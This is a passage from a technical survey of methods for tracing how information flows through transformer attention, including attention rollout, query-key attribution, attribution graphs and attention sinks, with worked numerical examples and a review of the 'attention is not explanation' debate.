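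Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, depend on K-composition. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should predict "Sally". At the "Sally" position, an early head writes the information that the previous token was "Aunt". The induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches this information in the key at "Sally", so the head attends there and raises the probability of "Sally". Rollout would find the link from the second "Aunt" through "Sally" to the first "Aunt", but it would treat the first "Aunt" as content that the model copied to the end, when its main effect was to help direct the induction head's attention to "Sally".

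Elhage and colleagues found that removing all the virtual heads from a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks had little effect on performance, so the combinations of heads that rollout follows were not the important ones in that model. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

### Attribution graphs and what they omit

A head's scores depend on whole vectors, so explaining them requires a way to describe what a vector contains. Researchers describe vectors in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to properties of the text, such as "this is a first name". A model seems to represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by an activation, plus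 an error term. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders at the AI company Anthropic to build attribution graphs, in which the nodes are mainly features active on one prompt. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with features and error terms, and froze the attention patterns and the normalisation. The effect of one feature on another then becomes linear, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

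$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all paths between the features that run through residual connections and the heads' output-value parts. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give an edge of 1.5.

An 18-layer model with features in place of feed-forward blocks and no error terms gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Error terms make the outputs match exactly for the prompt under study, but they don't guarantee that the mechanism is the same. Changing feature activations in both versions produced effects that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew over further layers.

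Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph has a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", which shows only that the model copied a word from earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older work on induction heads explained more. In another prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affected where heads attended.

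More recent graphs have the same gap. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also freezes the attention patterns, which makes the direct effects between nodes exact but leaves out how features affect attention.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap with query-key attribution. It works because the score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and vice versa. If the vectors are sums of features $f_i$ and $g_j$ with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, multiplying out gives

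$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, s_{ij} + \text{bias and error terms}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{f_i^T\, W_{QK}\, g_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the strength $s_{ij}$ of a pair depends only on the model's weights. If we ignore normalisation, only the activations change from prompt to prompt.

One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts replaces "Aunt Sally" with "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", so the model should predict "Sue". The features in the table come from that prompt, but the numbers are invented. The query is at the second "Mary" and the key is at "Sue".

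| Query feature | Key feature | Activations | Pair strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | token after "Mary" | 2 × 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Mary" | name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | token after "Mary" | 1 × 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The score is 4.7, and the two matching pairs supply nearly all of it. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern in the real model, with strong matching pairs and weak cross terms. This suggests the head makes two separate matches. If it had compared the positions on a single combined property, the cross terms would have been substantial too.

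The softmax turns a score into an attention weight by comparing it with the scores of other positions. If "Sue" has only one competitor, and that competitor's score rises from 3.7 to 6.7, the weight on "Sue" falls from 0.73 to 0.12, even though the four contributions to its own score haven't changed.

To find out which heads are worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph, and call these contributions head loadings. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they use sparse autoencoders at every layer and connect only features in adjacent layers. The drawback is that effects through the feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

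### What query-key attribution found

The Aunt Sally heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku combine two tendencies, one to attend to names in general and one to attend to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the features for aunt and uncle names at "Sally", only from the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. To get this effect, they had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads, possibly because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

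For the French equivalent of the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is", heads with "opposite" features on the query side carried the change from "small" to "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict synonyms of "small". In the multiple-choice case, the relevant heads attended to positions with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context required choosing an option. But error terms hid most of the computation that produced the "correct answer" features.

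The most informative case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", but answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". In both graphs, strong edges run from rather similar features at "banana", so the heads, rather than these features, explain the different answers. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group when they conflict. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

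The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either task that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

The interventions make these explanations more convincing than a list of large terms would be, but they cover only a handful of chosen prompts in one model. Kamath and colleagues note that their method explains attention scores but not how positions compete for attention, and that they have no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. The method also doesn't fully account for position, which affects the query-key calculation in the many models that use rotary position encoding. The number of feature pairs is a practical problem too, since a hundred active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs for a single head.

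### Features spread over several heads or layers

Explaining one head at a time could be misleading if a model divides one operation among several heads, a possibility called attention superposition. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an 18-layer model with multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer using features that each draw on their own mix of the layer's heads. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features looked less interpretable.

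They also looked for features spread across layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and one on each layer separately. The joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the separate ones to reach the same accuracy.

Both results are indirect, and Jermyn and colleagues present them as preliminary. A feature that may use any mix of heads is more flexible than one tied to a single head, so it should fit at least as well whether or not features are really spread across heads. The saving across layers could partly arise because both layers read the same information from the residual stream, which separate dictionaries have to represent twice. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), including Jermyn, still suspected that some features are spread across heads but had no confirmed example from a real language model.

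Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that where a feature moves and what it carries are linked, so it may be better to learn the two together than to explain them separately. They had less success explaining attention patterns directly, using a method that paired each query feature with exactly one key feature to avoid the huge number of combinations. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method explained, and it could not reproduce the patterns accurately with few active features.

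### Attention in later feature graphs

One response is to replace the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks an attention layer into many small units that each write in a single direction. Groups of units share a query-key part, which makes them hard to interpret separately, and the method can't find operations spread over several layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that include such units as nodes. For each unit, the website lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. However, the units are trained to imitate the original layers, so the causes of their attention may differ from those of the original heads.

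Another response is to change the model so that its attention is simpler, though this doesn't explain the original model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further to make its attention patterns sparse. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution score.

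ACC++, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), works on the original model and accounts for the softmax. It splits the matrix $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and treats each earlier component's output along each direction as a possible signal. It ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal that raised every position's score equally would get no credit, because it would leave the weights unchanged. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the heads that produced the signals.

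On IOI prompts, this reduced the average graph from the earlier version's 7,086 edges to 215 for Gemma-2 2B, and from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 Small. Using descriptions written by a language model, Franco and colleagues counted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small as interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This test shows only that a description fits better than chance. The method also can't trace what caused a feed-forward block to produce a signal.

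In GPT-2 Small, ACC++ found that the same name mover head attends for different reasons depending on the order of the names. After "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the recipient's name comes first, the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A map of the final copying step would look much the same in both cases. The signal ACC++ found for "Kelly" describes her position in the pair rather than her role as the recipient of the ball.

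A route also can't always be understood from the words alone. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that often avoids matches between places. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one that didn't belong. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The average cosine similarity between countries and their own cities was 0.17 in the residual stream, but the head's queries and keys turned this into −0.47.

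In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Query-key attribution identified a Zambian feature at "a", and the team traced this feature to an earlier head that had copied it from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries does not produce strong attention on its own.

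Luger and colleagues couldn't explain many other examples for this head. They suspect that some heads compare positions along many dimensions at once. If so, a few large feature pairs may never fully describe those heads.

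## What goes wrong when attention is combined across heads and layers?

Even with a good explanation of single heads, researchers still have to combine hundreds of them into one map. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, attributes half of every vector to the residual connection, and multiplies the layers' matrices together. Abnar and Zuidema made these choices to keep the method simple, but each can change which word scores highest. Newer methods fix some of the resulting errors but require other choices.

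### How much to credit to the residual connection

Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions supply about a fifth of what leaves BERT's attention block, where rollout assumes about half. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the balance in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. If $r$ is what the residual stream holds before a layer and $a$ is what the heads add, the heads' share is

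$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert r + a \rVert + \lVert a \rVert - \lVert r \rVert}{2\,\lVert r + a \rVert}$$

This is a Shapley value for two players, $r$ and $a$, with the length of their sum as the payoff. If $r = (4, 0)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, the heads' share is (5 + 1 − 4)/10 = 0.2. If $a = (-1, 0)$, it is (3 + 1 − 4)/6 = 0, because the heads only cancelled part of $r$.

They put these shares into rollout and compared the resulting scores with how strongly the predicted next word responded to a small change at each position. They measured error as the average distance the scores would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error averaged 0.62 with no residual connection, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured shares. In a text of 256 tokens, an error of 0.60 is about 153 positions. The table gives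 results for four of the models on Wikipedia text.

| | 256 tokens: none / half / measured | 2,048 tokens: none / half / measured |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B | 0.67 / 0.61 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.15 / 0.14 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.68 / 0.65 / 0.05 | 0.46 / 0.20 / 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 / 0.62 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.06 |

For BLOOM on long texts, fixing the share at one half works almost as well as measuring it. But this fails badly for Qwen2.5 32B, where the error compounds over 64 layers instead of BLOOM's 30.

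Herasimchyk and colleagues also multiplied the heads' output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. Rollout with adjusted shares correctly predicted whether the first and last tokens would gain or lose influence in all 24 comparisons, though four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

All these results are averages over many texts. They show that rollout with measured shares finds the right regions of a text, but not that it finds the right words in a particular sentence. For a single sentence, it makes more sense to use the actual residual vector at each position, as ALTI does.

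### Averaging heads that do different things

An average describes a layer well if its heads do similar work. In large decoders, many heads do very little on most words, and in the average they can outweigh the few that matter. Suppose the last word of the sentence about Mary and John attends through four heads in a layer. Three heads each give 0.9 to the first token, 0.05 to "Mary" and 0.05 to the rest. The fourth gives 0.1 to the first token, 0.8 to "Mary" and 0.1 to the rest. Suppose also that the first token's value vectors have length 0.1, all the others have length 1, and all the value vectors point the same way.

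| How the heads are combined | First token | "Mary" | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Largest weight, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Weight times vector length, summed and rescaled | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Taking the maximum keeps the fourth head's attention visible, but it still ranks the first token highest. It favors whichever head concentrates its attention most, even if that head copies almost nothing. It also ignores agreement between heads, so a position that gets 0.4 from each of ten heads ranks below one that gets 0.5 from a single head.

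Keeping the heads apart would avoid both problems, but every head receives the combined output of all the heads below it, so information can pass through any sequence of heads, one from each layer. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 8.9 trillion such sequences. Layer-wise attention tracing makes this manageable by following only heads with the same number, although the numbering is arbitrary. Metzger and colleagues report that same-numbered heads tend to perform the same task from layer to layer, but they support this only with examples.

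The best general remedy is to add up the vectors that all the heads copy from a position and then score the sum, as ALTI does. An idle head then counts for little because it copies little. Summing also suits a model that spreads one feature over several heads. However, the resulting map doesn't show individual heads. If one head copies (2, 0) from "Mary" and another copies (−2, 0), the sum is zero and "Mary" gets no credit. Information flow routes, which score each head's vectors separately, would keep both links.

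### Why the first token wins in a decoder

In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself. Take three tokens and let each spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. With rollout's half share for the residual connection, every layer has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.167 & 0.167 & 0.667 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third token's scores are the last row of the product of these matrices.

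| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| 12 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

Rollout is equivalent to a random walk from the top layer down to the input, where each row of a layer's attention matrix gives the probabilities of the next step. The walk can move from a later token to an earlier one but never back, so it stays at token 1 once it gets there, which makes token 1 an absorbing state of the Markov chain. In this example, nearly all the score ends up on token 1, even though no token attracts more attention than its neighbours.

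Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this happens in any deep enough decoder made only of attention layers, provided that its weight matrices are bounded. The softmax never reduces an allowed weight to exactly zero, so some of the score moves towards the beginning of the text at every layer.

Real models don't behave this way, and Herasimchyk and colleagues explain why the residual connection can prevent the collapse. In their analysis, the outcome depends on the sum of the heads' shares $\lambda$ over all the layers. If the sum grows without limit, as it does with any fixed share, the whole score still collapses onto the first token. If it stays finite, later tokens keep some of the score. In the three-token example, shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would leave about 0.47 on the third token, however many layers follow. The theorem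 concerns infinitely deep networks, so we can't use it to determine which case a real 32-layer model resembles. But even a smaller fixed share helps at realistic depths. With a share of 0.2, the three scores after 12 layers are 0.61, 0.21 and 0.18.

**Correcting for the receptive field.** A position's receptive field is the set of positions it can draw on. Abnar and Zuidema advised normalising by it in decoders but gave no formula. For maximum flow from token $m$ to position $n$ in a text of $N$ tokens, Metzger and colleagues divide by

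$$1 + (N - (n - m)) - m$$

The two $m$ terms cancel, leaving $1 + N - n$. As printed, the divisor is the same for every source token and can't change their ranking. This may be a misprint, but an unchanged ranking would fit their finding that GPT-2's first token still received the most flow.

A simple correction for rollout is to divide each score by the score that even attention would have produced. If a two-layer model gives the three tokens scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the ratios are 1.25, 1.48 and 0.56, so the second token ranks highest after the correction. In deep models, when rollout uses a residual share of one half, the divisors for late tokens approach zero and the ratios become unreliable, so it is better to correct the residual share first.

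Whether one should remove the bias at all depends on the question, because part of it is real. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the influence of each position on the last one in an untrained decoder, where attention is close to even. Without residual connections, the influence of a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through a long text is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

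for a model with $H$ layers. With one layer, every position counts the same. With two, a token 1% of the way in has a density of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one in the middle. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, so the curve becomes a U. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the formula's ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured sensitivity to each position. The U-shape was still there after training, along with new spikes where one document ended and the next began.

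An uncorrected map can therefore correctly show that early words have more influence than those in the middle. A corrected map shows which words have more influence than their position alone would give them, which is usually what someone looking for a verb's agent or instrument wants to know. Chowdhury cites a study by Hsieh and colleagues in which subtracting the purely positional part of attention helped models use information from the middle of long texts.

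### Attention sinks

The absorbing chain appears only when several layers are multiplied together, but a separate problem affects the weights in a single layer. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model went to the marker at the beginning of the text. This marker was an attention sink in about 80% of the model's heads. They define a sink as a token that receives an average weight of at least 0.3.

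Attention sinks make rollout collapse even faster. If every position gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, rollout that weights attention and the residual connection equally moves 40% of the remaining score to that token in each layer. After 12 layers, only 0.2% is left for all the other tokens.

Most of this attention carries little information. One head in Gemma 7B attends strongly to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. Barbero and colleagues measured the value vectors in this head and found that the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head does almost nothing when it attends to the marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has a short key as well as a short value. The first token's key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same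 direction as the queries.

Deleting the sink from the map and rescaling the other weights is a poor solution. A head that gives 0.98 of its attention to the sink, 0.015 to "Mary" and 0.005 to "John" would then seem to give "Mary" 75%, although it copies hardly anything from that token. Keeping the sink and weighting it by its value vector is safer, but it does not remove the problem entirely. In tests by Arras and colleagues, even ALTI-Logit gave the beginning marker high scores on Llama. Sinks can also form after the first token, depending on the input and the layer, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

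**What causes sinks?** *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how sinks form in Llama 2 7B. A head's output for a later token is an average of many value vectors, which evens out their differences. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output isn't averaged and varies much more from text to text. A few neurons in an early feed-forward block respond to this unusual output and write very large numbers into a few dimensions of the token's vector. In the next layer, those dimensions dominate the match between queries and keys.

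To test the first step, they blocked the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. Amplifying the difference between its head output and the average also made it a sink, but just making the output vector longer did not. This is good evidence that the lack of averaging can cause a sink, at least in this model.

GPT-2 forms its sinks differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes them to a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward block's effect on the position vectors, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. But other models that lack at least one of these components still have sinks, so there seems to be no single mechanism.

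It is also unclear whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues think they do, because sinks limit how much information mixes. When they removed the beginning marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing "greatest" to "best" disturbed the vectors at other positions much more. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that sinks are necessary for tasks in which a model must react only to a trigger. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report that training choices can suppress sinks without making a language model worse. The models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) have no sinks after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. A learned gate scales down each head's output, so a head can switch itself off without a sink. Sinks may therefore be necessary only when a head has no other way to do this.

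However, gates introduce a new source of error in flow tracking. If a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9 and the head's gate is 0.1, the effective weight is 0.09. A map made from the attention weights alone would overstate the link tenfold.

### Contributions that cancel

Scoring vectors instead of weights requires a rule for vectors that oppose each other. Suppose three positions contribute (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to (1, 1). ALTI gives a vector no credit if its L1 distance from the sum is greater than the sum's L1 length. Here the length is 2 and the distances are 3, 4 and 1, so the third position gets all the credit. Yet removing the first vector would change the sum by 3 and removing the second by 2, compared with 1 for the third.

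| | (3, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vector length | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Shapley value of the sum's length | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Signed projection onto the sum | 150% | −100% | 50% |

Vector lengths reflect the effect of removing each position, but they don't show that the first two together add only (1, 0), no more than the third does. Herasimchyk and colleagues use the Shapley value for the residual share. Applied to the three vectors here, it gives the first pair and the third vector equal importance. Computing it exactly becomes impractical with many positions, since each one doubles the number of subsets.

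The signed projection measures how far each vector points along the sum. It also gives the first pair a total of 50% and shows that the second vector opposes the first. But signed scores don't suit rollout, which treats scores as proportions. Two negative scores in successive layers would multiply into a positive one. The scores also become huge when the sum is close to zero.

Sun and colleagues document an extreme case of cancellation in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add very large values to the residual stream at a few tokens, usually including the first. These values persist through most of the network until one or more late blocks add almost exactly the opposite values. A method that measures the length of each block's output would assign enormous contributions to both the early and the late blocks at these tokens, even though their outputs nearly cancel.

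These large values may also distort the measured residual shares. Herasimchyk and colleagues calculate each length over all the tokens in a text at once. If 255 tokens have vectors of length 10 and the first has one of length 1,000, the first token accounts for 97.5% of the sum of squares. The heads' share for the whole text would then mostly reflect a token that barely changes from layer to layer. Computing the share separately for each position would avoid this.

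ALTI's rule did better than vector lengths when Ferrando and colleagues removed the top-ranked words, so ignoring opposed vectors doesn't seem to ruin results on average, though it can hide an important link in a particular sentence. The most careful remedy is to carry the separate vectors through all the layers, as DecompX does, and turn them into scores only at the end.

### Feed-forward blocks and normalisation

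Vectors can be carried separately without error as long as each step is linear, meaning that the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects. Feed-forward blocks are not linear. In many current models, the block multiplies two projections of its input. Sun and colleagues found that for tokens with very large values, the result is close to the square of a single projection. Suppose "courier" and "truck" each add 1 to that projection. Alone, each would produce an output of 1, but together they produce $(1 + 1)^2 = 4$, and the extra 2 comes from their combination rather than from either word.

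Giving each word half of the 4 is a convention and can't be measured. Blanking out either word would lower the output by 3, so the two drops would add up to 6, more than the whole output. The straight-line approximation in DecompX has the same problem, and it was designed for BERT's simpler blocks. This matters for semantic roles because a model might well respond to a combination such as "courier as the subject of *delivered*", which separate scores for each word can't represent.

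Normalisation causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a vector is the sum of two parts, (3, 0) from one word and (0, 4) from another, and the model divides it by its length, 5. Fixing the divisor at 5, as Kobayashi and colleagues do in effect, splits the actual result exactly into (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). But this split doesn't correctly predict what would happen if the second word were missing. The divisor would then be 3, and the first part would become (1, 0).

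The same division explains why a sink passes on so little about its word. If a few dimensions hold values near 1,000 and the rest hold values near 1, dividing by the vector's length shrinks everything specific to the word to about a thousandth, so the resulting vector is nearly the same for every text.

Herasimchyk and colleagues left out both steps and still matched the measured influence of positions closely. This makes sense because both steps work on one position at a time and can't move information between positions. They affect what a vector contains and how strongly it counts, which matters more for individual words. Value Zeroing, which recomputes the whole layer, ranked words better than ALTI, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from including the feed-forward block.

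Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, say rollout produces noisy maps of images because it neglects non-linear functions and residual connections. They are right about the non-linear functions, but rollout does include the residual connection, though only with a fixed share. They recommend a form of relevance propagation by Chefer and colleagues that starts from the predicted class.

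*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also shows that normalisation can be removed from GPT-2 models up to the largest size. A vector can then be separated into its parts without a fixed divisor, but the result is a different model. In the medium-sized version, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600. Without normalisation, its length stayed between roughly 300 and 500, like those of other tokens' vectors, though the heads may have kept some preference for the first position.

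### Long inputs and other kinds of attention

All of this becomes harder with long texts. A single head's attention matrix for 100,000 tokens has 10 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need about 20 terabytes. Half of each matrix is zero in a decoder, so careful storage could halve this. Models normally avoid the problem by computing attention in small blocks and never storing the full matrix, so the weights that rollout needs are unavailable.

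Tracing a single position makes rollout feasible. One starts with a score of 1 at that position, multiplies by the top layer's matrix, and then multiplies the resulting list of scores by each lower layer's matrix in turn. Each block of attention weights can be recomputed from the saved queries and keys and then discarded. The memory for the scores grows linearly with the length of the text, though the computing time still grows with the square of the length.

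Maximum flow has no such shortcut. Going from 256 to 2,048 tokens multiplies the computation by 4,096, by Abnar and Zuidema's estimate. Metzger and colleagues suggest reducing it by skipping layers, averaging neighbouring layers into one, or grouping tokens such as "predict" and "ed". Grouping the pieces of a word is fairly harmless, but merging layers can delete routes. If layer 1 moves information from "package" to "delivered" and layer 2 moves it on to "truck", a single averaged layer contains both links but no two-step path from "package" to "truck".

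The difficulty with DecompX is memory, because it stores a vector for every pair of tokens. With 2,048 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, one layer takes about 34 gigabytes.

**Sparse attention** lets each position attend to only some of the others, which makes the flow graph smaller. With a window of 4,096 tokens, information from 100,000 tokens back must pass through at least 25 layers, so its origin is even harder to trace from one layer's weights. Wu and colleagues proved that a window slows the drift towards the first token but does not stop it. If all positions can attend to a fixed opening passage, the scores gather on that passage and each of its tokens keeps a share.

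Many sparse methods deliberately keep the sinks visible. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes one, DuoAttention, which gives some heads access to the whole text and limits the others to the first tokens and the most recent ones. Averaging these two kinds of head would make long-distance links hard to see next to the sinks. The flow graph also has to use the same restrictions as the model run, or it will contain links the model could not have used.

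**Linear attention** drops the softmax and keeps a running summary of the text in place of the individual keys and values. In its simplest form, the summary is a matrix to which each token adds the product of its value and key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (k_j^T q_t)\, v_j$$

In the sum on the right, the output $o_t$ is still a weighted combination of value vectors, so each earlier token's weight can be recovered. These weights needn't add up to 1, and they can be negative. For example, the query (1, 1) and the keys (2, 0) and (0, −1) give weights of 2 and −1. Rollout can't treat them as proportions, for the same reason it can't use signed projections. Methods that follow vectors can handle them, since the output is linear in the values once the weights are fixed. Versions that let old information fade need an extra factor in each token's weight to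 account for the fading since that token was added to the summary.

Hybrid models alternate linear attention layers with ordinary attention layers. A single map of such a model has to combine signed weights from the linear layers with proportions from the ordinary ones, so vectors are a more natural common unit. Even with vectors, an early word may reach the output through a summary that also covers thousands of other words, and small errors at each step can add up to more than the word's contribution.

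## How can a map of attention flow be tested?

Different ways of combining heads and layers give different maps for the same sentence, and nobody can tell which map is right just by looking. A map is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on. A map of the courier sentence that links "delivered" to "truck" is plausible, but it isn't faithful if blocking all information from "truck" leaves the model's prediction unchanged. A faithful map can also be implausible, for example when a model has learned to recognise angry reviews by their punctuation.

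### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about this difference concerned models simpler than transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied text classifiers and question-answering models with a single attention layer. An LSTM, an older type of network, first read the text in both directions, so each word's vector already contained some context when the attention layer weighted it.

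Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They used rank correlations to compare the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Across their datasets, the average correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for gradients and from −0.01 to 0.47 for leaving words out.

Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. To test this, they kept every word's vector fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference, even when one word had most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste"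 and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for patients whom the model identified as diabetic from their hospital records. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words determine the answer in those records.

Suppose the model's score is a weighted average of one number per position, and the number is −4 at both "waste" and "was" and 0 elsewhere. Moving a weight of 0.9 from one word to the other then leaves the score at −3.6. The number at "was" can be that low because the LSTM has already brought in information from other words.

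Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for new weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and optimised new weights for each text separately. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will fit. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

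They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On a set of news articles, a model forced to weight all positions equally had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for a perfect classifier) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for normal attention. Changing the weights of a model that doesn't need them doesn't test whether attention explains predictions. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these ordinary models that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

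Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete second model to imitate the predictions of the first while attending differently. Its training loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat{y}$ stands for the predictions and $\alpha$ for the attention weights of the new model $a$ and the original model $b$. TVD and KL measure how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. On all four datasets that they tested this way, the new models predicted about as well as the originals with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

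The alternative weights were given to a much simpler model that looks at each word by itself, to test whether they were equally meaningful. The table shows that model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
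| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

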